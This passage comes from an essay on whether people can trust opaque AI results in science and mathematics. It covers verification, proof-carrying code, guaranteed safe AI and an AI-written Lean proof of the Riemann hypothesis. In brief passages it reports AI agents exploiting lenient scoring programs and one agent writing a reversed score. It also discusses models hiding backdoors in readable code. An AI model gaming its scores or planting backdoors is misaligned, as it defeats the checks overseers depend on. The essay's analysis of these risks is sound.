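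The list suits simulations better than neural networks. A climate modeller starts from physical equations and can check whether the program solves them. Flint's cat classifier has no exact specification, so there is much less to verify. Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence if their developers trained them on the same data, because they may all have learned the same mistake.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) adapts the account to machine learning. In this version, the evidence for reliability falls under three headings: technical performance, links to established science and expertise, and acceptance by other scientists after debate and replication. Reliability here means a propensity to get things right over an appropriate range of cases, so past accuracy is only evidence of it.

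Durán argues that accuracy alone can be worthless, using the example of a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Using about 1,850 ID photos, they got a score of 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that, given one random photo of each kind, the network would rate the criminal's as more criminal about 95% of the time. (Durán misreads this as the share of photos it classified correctly.) When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy dropped to 48%, so the original had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán argues that they still had no justification for calling anyone a criminal on this basis. What counts as a crime depends on law and society, and their work ignored nearly everything that researchers know about why people commit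 crimes.

Transparency probably would have helped here, although Durán thinks otherwise. Wu and Zhang also reported which facial features differed between the groups, including the curve of the upper lip. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses of data at the University of Washington, suggested that the network was mostly detecting smiles. The non-criminals' photos came from the web, where people tend to post pictures that make them look pleasant. Knowing something about what the network might be responding to made the flaw much easier to spot.

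Computational reliabilism therefore requires more than passing tests. It requires a lot of understanding, though more of the subject matter and the methods than of the network's internal workings. Durán leaves open how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. The theory would give little guidance to a hospital with a very accurate model that its specialists find implausible, even though people most want guidance in cases like this.

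### Suggestions and findings

Sometimes a model doesn't need to be very reliable. Duede uses an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right. It doesn't matter if a chemist gets an idea from a dream, as long as the experiment works. Similarly, scientists can take suggestions from an opaque network if they then support them by other means, as the knot theorists did.

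The search for antibiotics is a good example. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues reported training a neural network on 2,335 molecules to predict which ones would stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They ran it on a library of about 6,000 compounds and tested 99 of its top suggestions in the laboratory, of which 51 worked. One, which they named halicin, also cured infected mice. The network was wrong about nearly half of the molecules tested, an excellent result for a search, though it would be unacceptable in a diagnostic test. The evidence that halicin works comes from the laboratory and mouse tests, and it would be just as strong if the researchers had picked the compound at random.

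This works because chemists can test a molecule cheaply without trusting the network. They can still miss molecules that work, since researchers rarely test those the network ranks low. Stokes and colleagues tested 63 of the lowest-ranked molecules, and two of them worked.

In other cases scientists treat the output as the finding. Duede puts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, in this group. He thinks opacity is a real problem in these cases, because past accuracy usually falls short of the justification a scientific discipline demands. In 2022 he wrote that nobody had yet established a way to justify such findings without relying on either past accuracy or the network's internal logic.

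In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2025) argues that generative models such as AlphaFold 3 will always make some things up, because their possible outputs vastly outnumber the examples they are trained on. There are about 10^130 possible chains of just 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. AlphaFold 3 has produced detailed structures where none exist, and because the network is opaque, its developers can't trace such an error to a faulty part and repair it. Scientists can instead judge the reliability of the whole workflow, in which they use what they already know about proteins to throw out or qualify doubtful predictions. For example, AlphaFold gives each part of a structure a confidence score, and biologists know that low scores often mark stretches with no fixed shape.

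Some machine learning researchers instead propose treating outputs that look too different from the training data as hallucinations. In experiments on small models, a filter based on this idea removed 95% of hallucinations. Rathkopf objects that a real discovery may also look different from the training data, so the filter could remove what scientists were hoping to find. The workflow approach avoids this problem but, as Rathkopf acknowledges, works only in mature fields. Scientists in a new field have the least knowledge to help them catch an opaque model's mistakes, though they might gain the most from using one.

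### Whether people meet the same standard

People are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics often hold AI to a standard that human decision-makers don't meet. When a judge explains a sentence, she gives her reasons, and nobody expects her to describe the activity of her neurons. They think people should expect about the same kind of explanation from an algorithm, and that demands to see its inner workings go well beyond this.

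People's stated reasons may not be their real ones, either. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers favoured the one on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choices by the knit or feel of the fabric, and nearly all of them denied that position had played a part when the researchers asked. If a bank's stated reasons for refusing a loan were as unreliable as these, the applicant would learn little from them.

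A common reply is that people can predict one another fairly well without any theory of the brain. They have similar bodies and needs, grow up among other people, and know from their own case what it is like to be tired or tempted. This lets them infer a lot from a little evidence. An examiner who watches a learner drive for forty minutes doesn't check whether the learner can tell a child from a plastic bag, because anyone who drives that well can. The same inference is risky with a machine. A person who could solve hard mathematics problems would not normally think that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, but language models have done both. The same test score may therefore be much weaker evidence about a model than about a person.

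The reply justifies some double standard, but it doesn't show that designers have to look inside the model. They could instead test it on many more cases than they would give a person, including ones that no person would get wrong. Testing a model is easier in some ways than testing a judge, since a developer can run a million trials on identical copies of the model. But judges have different quirks, so their errors partly cancel out across a court system. If every court used the same model, they would all make its mistakes.

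## The view that checking a solution can replace grasping it

Someone who wouldn't trust a model based on its test results may still trust one of its answers if there is a way to check it. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two without knowing who solved it or how. People who think checking a solution can replace grasping it want AI systems to deliver more of their work in a form that people can check, so that nobody has to understand the system or even the solution.

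### Easier to check than to find

Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP, for grids of any size, because a computer can quickly check a filled-in grid. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given such evidence. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that finding a solution is sometimes much harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it.

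Many of the tasks that people want AI to do don't have solutions that are this easy to check. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of chess in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*. People can check a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician, but to judge a chess move they must either be good at chess or trust the player who suggested it.

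### Sorting on sixteen wires

Sorting networks, which are unrelated to neural networks, show how such a check works. A sorting network has several parallel wires, each carrying one number, and a series of comparators, each joining two wires. A comparator sends the smaller of its two numbers to the upper wire and the larger to the lower one. The designer fixes the position of every comparator in advance, and the numbers should leave the network in order.

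Five comparators are enough to sort any four numbers on four wires. They join wires 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. If the numbers arrive as 3, 1, 4, 2, the first two comparators change nothing, the next two produce 1, 3, 2, 4, and the last one swaps the middle pair.

Small networks are much harder to design for sixteen wires. Each comparator can connect any of 120 pairs of wires, so there are about 10^125 ways to place sixty comparators one after another. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Pulsation* (2019) adds that the problem easily misleads search programs, because the way to a better network may lead through larger ones or ones that sort fewer inputs correctly. Around 1970, Milton Green found a network with sixty comparators, largely by hand. Programs, including the evolutionary search that Valsalam and Miikkulainen (2013) describe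 in *Using Symmetry and Evolutionary Search to Minimize Sorting Networks*, have since found different networks of the same size.

Suppose a program produces such a network and nobody can see why its layout works. Sixteen different numbers can arrive in about 21 trillion orders, but testing them all is unnecessary. By a theorem called the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list of numbers. Sixteen wires allow only 2^16 = 65,536 such lists. Running them all through sixty comparators takes fewer than four million comparisons, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

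To prove the principle, suppose a network sorts some list wrongly, putting a larger number x above a smaller number y. In the original list, replace every number that is at least x with 1, and every other number with 0. This never reverses the order of two numbers, so each comparator moves the zeros and ones just as it moved the numbers they replaced. (If two equal digits meet, swapping them makes no difference.) The output then has a 1 where x was and a 0 below it where y was, so the network also fails on a list of zeros and ones. Therefore, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones correctly must sort every list correctly.

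For example, the four-wire network without its last comparator turns 3, 1, 4, 2 into 1, 3, 2, 4, with the 3 above the 2. Replacing 3 and 4 with 1, and the others with 0, gives the input 1, 0, 1, 0. The network turns this into 0, 1, 0, 1, which is also out of order.

Checking all 65,536 lists verifies the network rather than testing it on a sample, but the check depends on the network consisting only of comparators in fixed positions. Flint's neural network for sorting could pass all 65,536 cases and still fail on other numbers, because it can do more with a number than compare it with another. The person who runs the check doesn't have to know why this particular layout works, but somebody had to recognize it as a network of comparators and prove a theorem about all such networks.

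Each extra wire also doubles the time the check takes. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that AI agents built a 31-wire network with 180 comparators, which equals the smallest known. A program checked it on all 2.1 billion lists of zeros and ones within about fifteen seconds. At that speed, checking a 64-wire network would take thousands of years. The check does not show that a network is as small as possible, which is much harder to establish.

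Checking a solution that nobody understands doesn't help much if nobody understands the checker either. An agent had also written the program that checked the 31-wire network, so a second agent, which never saw that program, wrote another checker. Such precautions were necessary because agents elsewhere in the project exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually at the first attempt. In one of the three runs without human involvement, an agent wrote a score that rewarded the wrong direction, and none of the safeguards caught it.

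Verified networks can remain unexplained for a long time. Sergeev (2018) explained how Green's network works in *Some comments on the structure of the best known networks*, nearly fifty years after Green found it, and knew of no earlier published analysis. The first 32 comparators put the numbers into a partial order in which the largest and smallest are already in place, and the other 28 sort the remaining groups. The same analysis also explains a network by David Van Voorhis, which needs 61 comparators but finishes in nine rounds instead of ten. It differs from Green's only in how it sorts eight numbers from the middle of the order. The computer-found networks have a different structure, so Sergeev's explanation doesn't apply to them, though they sort just as reliably.

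### Programs that come with proofs

In 1996 the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee used the fact that checking a proof is easier than finding one to let a computer safely run software from untrusted sources. The core of an operating system, called the kernel, can run a user's program faster without supervising it, but a faulty program might then corrupt the whole machine's memory. In their scheme, the kernel's makers publish a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may touch. Whoever supplies a program must attach a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel works out from the code what the proof has to establish, checks the proof, and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

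In proof-carrying code, a program comes with a proof that it obeys a safety policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the program. In tests on small programs that filter network traffic, the kernel took between one and three milliseconds to check each proof. The check works regardless of who wrote the program or what they intended. If someone tampers with the code, either the proof no longer fits and the kernel rejects it, or the proof still fits and the altered program is also safe. But "safe" means only that the program obeys the policy, so a filter that keeps to its part of memory but discards the messages it should keep would pass.

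Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose something similar for AI systems that act in the world. Their framework has three components:

- **A world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification**, which states what effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier**, which proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

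One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification would require it to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen. The world model would relate molecular structures to disease, because defining a dangerous sequence requires some account of what it does in a body. For each sequence, the verifier would have to establish that the risk of harm is below a set limit.

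Dalrymple and colleagues say that such a guarantee would hold even if nobody could interpret the AI. People wouldn't have to understand the proof either, only the few hundred lines of code needed to check it. Ideally, they would also understand the world model, which may be much easier than understanding the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

A proof that an AI is safe in a world model applies to the real world only if the model is accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an AI proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for a thousand steps is about 99.9%. If ε is one in a thousand, it drops to about 37%, even if the proof is flawless. They reply that every approach to safety relies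 on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is fair, but it doesn't provide a way to find ε for a model of something like an economy. Specifications are also hard to write for most of what people want from AI.

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is a British government programme that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since 2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such a "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, which made it less worthwhile to train specialised ones for the job.

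Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools with which AI agents can write and check proofs at scale. An international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. It is due to end in 2027. This choice has a good precedent in an earlier American military project, in which attackers failed to break formally verified software, including on a helicopter. For now, though, the programme is closer to proof-carrying code than to the 2024 framework, because its first targets are ordinary software rather than AI systems acting in the world.

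Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and examine carefully. So even the strongest supporters of verification want people to understand something, though they hope it can be smaller and simpler than the AI.

### Letting an opaque model write a readable program

Skalse's post proposes a way to get trustworthy answers when people can't check them directly. A trained neural network would write a computer program that people can read, and the program, rather than the network, would produce the answers. By examining the program, people could trust its chess moves, for example, even if they couldn't judge the moves or understand the network that wrote the program.

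For example, developers can train a language model to give medical advice and be fairly sure that it won't recommend homeopathy, but they can't try every possible question. If the model wrote an expert system with explicit medical rules, they might be able to establish that no question would lead it to recommend homeopathy. Expert systems went out of fashion partly because they take so much work to build. Skalse mentions Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, which took a large team four years, but language models could now do this work over a weekend.

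Several commenters doubt that readable programs could do the tasks people care about. One says that hand-made rules would break on the many edge cases in interesting tasks. Another, much like the commenter who compared language models to Microsoft Word, suspects that intelligence is too messy to read. Skalse answers that, if so, interpretability must fail too, because a full explanation of a network would show that a readable program for its task exists. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to explain a trained network completely, but it is weaker against Amodei's more modest goal of detecting problems such as deception.

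A third commenter suggests a compromise, which Skalse largely accepts. A chess program could search through possible moves with ordinary code and detect features of a position, such as whether three pawns stand in front of the king, with perhaps a thousand short functions. A neural network would still weigh these features, but it could be smaller, which would leave less for people to explain.

Skalse also acknowledges that the network must not hide a backdoor that the program's readers can't detect. Human programmers can already do this. In the Underhanded C Contest, which began in 2005, they competed to write short, innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehaved. A capable model might be better at it, so readers would be wise to ask for a formal proof as well. The proposal also requires more of people than proof-carrying code does, because they have to understand the program themselves.

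### Whether understanding is just the ability to verify

Everyone mentioned so far could accept that checking a solution differs from understanding it, and that checking is sometimes enough. A stronger claim is that the two are the same, so people who can verify a solution already understand it and have nothing to regret.

The best case for this thesis starts from how unreliable the feeling of understanding is. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Kempe's readers presumably felt they understood why the theorem was true, but they needed a better check. A defender can add that a proof consists of its steps, so someone who has confirmed them all has missed nothing. Critics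 who think this person still lacks something should explain what it is and how anyone could tell.

The philosopher Michael Dummett gave a related argument in the 1970s. He thought that understanding a mathematical statement means being able to recognise a proof of it. Otherwise, he argued, people could understand a statement differently without the difference showing in what they did, and nobody could teach or learn its meaning. But Dummett was writing about knowing what a statement means. Heawood knew what the four-colour theorem meant and would presumably have recognised a proof, but neither he nor anyone else at the time could explain why it was true.

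A defender of the thesis also has to specify who does the verifying. If running a proof assistant counts, then anyone who can run Lean understands every theorem in its library, including theorems whose statements they can't read. The defender could require people to check the steps themselves. But then nobody understands a proof that is too long for a person to check, and checking by machine no longer provides the understanding it was supposed to.

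### The four-colour theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken produced such a proof in 1976. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour, and considered one with as few regions as possible. They showed that this map must contain at least one of 1,936 arrangements of regions. A computer then established that each arrangement could be replaced with a smaller one, and that any four-colouring of the resulting map would lead to a four-colouring of the original. The smaller map must have a four-colouring, because the original was the smallest map without one. The original therefore has one too, which contradicts the assumption. The computer took over a thousand hours, and no person could have repeated its work by hand.

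In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a new kind of mathematics. Mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could take it in and check it as a whole. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this proof. Mathematicians accepted it because they believed that the machine and its program worked properly, and their evidence for that came from experience. In his view, they had either not proved the theorem or changed what they meant by "proof" to allow a kind of experiment.

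Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. Simon has proved so many important theorems that they start to accept further results because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians had to trust Simon.

Paul Teller (1980) replied that people survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, and that surveyability is not part of what makes it a proof. A computer gives them another way to find out. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker (1980) pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations, which meant trusting that whoever did them was competent and careful. On their view, mathematics had depended partly on experience long before mathematicians used computers.

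Tyler Burge argued in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that relying on a computer doesn't have to make mathematical knowledge empirical, because a computer can pass on a justification that doesn't depend on experience. Burge holds that people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents to them as true, provided that they can understand it and have no reason to doubt it. They need their eyes to read the message, but they also need their eyes to read a proof in a book, and nobody concludes that the theorem rests on evidence about ink. They rely on memory in much the same way in any proof that takes more than a moment.

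Whether a program is a rational source in Burge's sense is debatable, since people usually trust programs because of who wrote them and how well they have worked. But this dispute is about whether and how people can *know* a theorem from a computer's proof. Even if Burge is right, someone could know in this way that four colours are enough for any map without understanding why. His argument supports the view that checking gives people all the knowledge they need, but not the thesis that checking is understanding.

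The later history of the theorem counts against that thesis. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, report that mathematicians worried in 1976 that the program might contain errors and that nobody could see for themselves why the theorem was true. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in which the proof assistant Coq checked every step. This largely settled the worry about errors, although proof assistants can have errors too, and Yu and Jia mention one that briefly let Coq certify false theorems in the early 2010s. But Gonthier's work hardly helped a reader who wanted to know why four colours are enough, as it should have if understanding were just verification.

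### What someone who has only checked cannot do

Defenders of the thesis asked what a person who has checked every step could still lack. Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, answers without relying on a feeling of insight. In *Mathematical Understanding* (2026), he argues that understanding is a set of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can justify each step, but can also see how one might have discovered the proof and find others like it.

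Avigad compares two proofs of an old fact about sums of two squares. The numbers 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are both sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 4² + 7². This always works. One proof multiplies everything out and rearranges it:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone who remembers school algebra can verify this line completely, but it doesn't show where the right-hand side came from or why such a formula should exist.

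The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. The norm of such a number is a² + b², which equals (a + bi)(a − bi). The norm of a product equals the product of the norms. Every sum of two squares is the norm of one of these numbers, so the product of two such sums is also a norm, and therefore a sum of two squares.

Both proofs establish the same theorem with equal certainty. But suppose someone asks whether the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b², such as 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², also has that form. A person who has grasped the second proof can replace i with a square root of −2. The norm is then a² + 2b², and the same argument shows that the product must have this form. For example, 3 · 11 = 33 = 1² + 2·4². A person who has only verified the first formula would have to guess how to change it. They could check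 a new formula if someone gave them one, but they would have no particular reason to expect that one existed.

So someone who has checked every step of an argument but can't explain, adapt or extend it doesn't understand it, in the ordinary sense of the word. They have one of the relevant abilities and lack most of the others. This answers the demand for an observable difference between checking and understanding. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1908 that most people want to know both whether each step is correct and why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another".

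A defender of verification still has a partial reply, because abilities come in degrees. A person who has worked through a proof can usually do a little more than check it, such as notice which assumptions it used. Avigad also admits that talk of understanding is vague and depends on context. A teacher may expect a student to solve standard problems, while a researcher may expect a colleague to prove new theorems.

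But Avigad thinks that people depend on understanding when they check proofs themselves. An ordinary proof can be enormously long when written out in full formal detail, and a single mistake anywhere would ruin it. He argues that mathematicians can still be confident in their proofs because they understand them, not because they check them formally. Only a machine can check proofs without this understanding. The bolder thesis is therefore wrong about human readers, who often need some understanding to verify anything long.

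Avigad's account leaves open how anyone comes to have the abilities involved in understanding, so a community of researchers or a neural network could have them too. If an AI system found a proof, explained the purpose of each part and adapted it to new problems, it would on this account understand the proof, even if no person did. This might reassure someone who only wants further theorems, but it would be less comforting to a mathematician who wanted to understand the proof personally. *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, asks readers to imagine that Lean has verified a proof that P and NP are different, but that they can't understand it. They would know for certain that some solutions are easier to check than to find, and the post asks whether that would satisfy them.

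## The view that a solution nobody understands is unfinished

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had been working on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. On 20 November 2026 he released a proof written entirely in Lean, about 17 million lines long, that nobody had read. By the next day several independent programs had checked every step, so the hypothesis is proved. Mathematicians learned that it was true before any of them could say why, and many still consider the work unfinished.

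### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for any s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on. Mathematicians extend this function to the complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where a is the real part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The position of the zeros determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, the standard estimate of how many primes there are below 10^100 is about 4.4 × 10^97, and the hypothesis guarantees that this estimate is off by less than 10^51.

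Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the archive contains 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about sixteen years. Alpöge also had a prose draft of more than 250,000 pages, which he chose not to release. He admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

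Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, who works on formal mathematics at Imperial College London, posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof that an AI has written (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel, the small program inside Lean that checks each step?

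*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all the files compiled without errors on the day of the release. But Lean files can contain instructions that run during compilation, and malicious instructions might interfere with the result. So people also exported the raw proof as about 62 gigabytes of plain data and ran separate checking programs on it. One program, nanoda, accepted the proof after 28 minutes. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

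A proof could pass all this and still prove the wrong statement, for instance if one of its files redefined the zeta function. Volunteers therefore wrote a short file containing only the statement of the hypothesis, using definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Two comparison programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming agent from the company whose model had helped find the proof. Dozens of people also compiled the files and got the same exported proof, which makes his use of that agent less worrying. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities responded officially with a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the organisations supporting Lean and Mathlib endorsed. The statement answered all four of Buzzard's questions favourably and declared "full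 confidence" in the proof.

Anyone who accepts the theorem on this basis still has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, but several checkers written by different programmers would all have to miss the same mistake. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which are principles mathematicians routinely rely on. The first makes two statements equal if they imply each other. The second lets mathematicians pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets them treat related objects as the same, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4.

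The formal statement is one line long. In words, for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the statement excludes that point.) Experts had examined Mathlib's definitions, and a theorem Guy Robin proved in 1984 provides a more indirect check on them. He showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every whole number n above 5040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ · n · ln ln n, where γ is about 0.577. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with earlier Lean work to prove Robin's inequality, and the result also passed. People can understand this inequality without knowing how Mathlib defines the zeta function.

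On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of another, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. People could read this proof, unlike Alpöge's. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the proof fails because the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

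The checks did something that human readers might have taken years to do, or done badly, but they did not provide an explanation. Buzzard told a reporter a few days after the release, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### From a first proof to a textbook

Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, had warned about this situation in July in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) asks readers to suppose that AI will soon be able to do a good part of mathematical research, and then to work out what mathematicians want from solving problems.

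Tao describes five stages of solving mathematical problems: generation, verification, exposition, digestion and canonicalization. Mathematicians might start by trying to solve as many problems as possible, but if they aim only for this they will produce a lot of wrong solutions, so they also need to verify them. Proofs that pass verification by proof assistants may still be ones nobody understands, so somebody has to write a clear explanation. Even this achieves little until other mathematicians absorb the ideas and use them in their own work. Finally, the result should become part of the standard theory of its field, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this last stage the slowest and the most valuable.

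Mathematicians rarely had to distinguish these stages before. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, which students then learned and other people applied elsewhere, so the number of problems solved was a reasonable guide to the other stages. Tao expects it to stop being one because of Goodhart's law: when people target a measure, it stops being a good measure. AI companies have strong reasons to target this one, since solving a famous problem is good publicity.

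If AI speeds up the first stage more than the others, unfinished work will accumulate between stages. This had already begun by autumn. OpenAI released 377 results in October, most from a single prompt, and when Buzzard posted his questions in November, nobody had yet run the full tests on many of those results.

Tao thinks that AI can also make exposition worse by removing the signs that a step is hard, so that routine and hard steps look equally easy. When human authors find a step hard, they tend to apologise, change notation or prove a lemma with unusual care, and readers learn where to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled through papers by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, which frustrated him but taught him how Bourgain thought.

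Tao proposes as a rule of thumb that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on their result should not publish it, and that a proof no human can explain "should be viewed as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". Alpöge's proof was incomplete by this standard on 20 November. He seems to have thought so too, since he was planning a proper write-up and talks.

The rule may be no stricter than the one mathematicians apply to each other. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem from the late twentieth century, has a proof of more than ten thousand pages by about a hundred authors. Probably nobody could give an expert talk on all of it, but somebody could explain each part when it was written. Flint defended ordinary engineering in a similar way, arguing that a programmer can use a database without understanding it because other people do. By contrast, nobody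 understood large parts of the Riemann proof.

### The theorem economy

Tao's later stages have never earned mathematicians much credit. Mathematicians get jobs and prizes mainly for being the first to prove things, and much less for explaining a result well or finding the right definitions. David Bessis, who left mathematical research more than fifteen years ago, calls this the theorem economy. But he thinks the main benefit of pure mathematics is how it changes the way people think. Nobody gets this benefit by copying out an answer. While theorems were scarce, they were still a reasonable sign of understanding, because people had to understand a lot to prove a hard one. If a company can produce them by the hundred, a new theorem is no longer good evidence that anybody has understood anything.

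In April 2026 Bessis imagined an AI company spending billions of dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and producing a Lean proof of two million lines within a year. He urged mathematicians to decide in advance what they would say. He returned to this scenario in *Beyond the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), three days after Alpöge's release. The real proof had taken seven months to arrive and was more than eight times as long as the one he had imagined.

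Bessis also expected that once someone had taken the credit for being first, others would have less reason to clean up the proof. Researchers had spent years on a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on packing spheres when a company, Math Inc, used AI to finish it. The result was correct but hard to use, and rewriting it would earn little recognition. Bessis predicted that formal mathematics would split into a library that people understand and "Mathslop", his term for correct proofs that nobody understands.

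An unexplained solution could therefore leave mathematicians worse off than an open problem. Tao (2026) raised this worry on the social network Mastodon on 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced a solution to his example, the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem asks whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down. Tao pointed out that the answer would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers already know what their simulations can and cannot do. He thought the problem was valuable mostly because people would need new ideas to solve it, and that a solution that came mainly from AI could spoil it as a source of such ideas.

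That month, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed an open letter that described problem-solving as a means to "conceptual understanding and insight". *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes the letter as a sign that early enthusiasm for AI proofs had given way to caution.

### Two meanings of "proof"

If understanding is the aim, an unintelligible argument may not count as a proof. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) responded to OpenAI's announcement in *After Math* by distinguishing two meanings of "proof". A logical proof is one that a machine can check step by step without understanding it. An intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, pass on to other experts and use to make further progress.

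Nobody used to be able to construct a very complicated logical proof without understanding some of the ideas behind it, but AI systems now can. De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution has to be both logical and intelligible, so OpenAI had provided an answer but not yet a solution. They are just as strict about arguments that are intelligible but not fully proved, citing a 1993 complaint that one of William Thurston's great insights, which he published without a complete proof, risked becoming a roadblock for other mathematicians.

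In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, published after Alpöge's release, De Toffoli and Duede gave a further reason why proofs should be intelligible and shareable. A proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it themselves.

A Lean proof does better on this point than they suggest. Anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can download Alpöge's proof and check it without trusting him, Anthropic or Claude. A person who runs the check still depends on the people who wrote the checkers, but most mathematicians who cite Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depend on other people at least as much, because few have read all of it. Running the check doesn't show which ideas make the theorem true.

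De Toffoli and Duede don't dispute that a formal proof provides certainty, so the disagreement over the word "proof" matters less than it seems. They are right that mathematicians had asked for more than certainty. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars each for the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, says it wants a proof because a proof brings understanding as well as certainty.

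Attaching a readable paper to the code may not help. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came with both a manuscript and a Lean proof. Torres summarises a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that found the two do not correspond. Readers may then follow the paper and wrongly believe that Lean has checked what they read.

### What people can do with a bare fact

Knowing that a theorem is true can be useful even to people who don't know why it is true. Mathematicians have published thousands of results that they proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or a generalisation of it, and have since proved many of them without that assumption.

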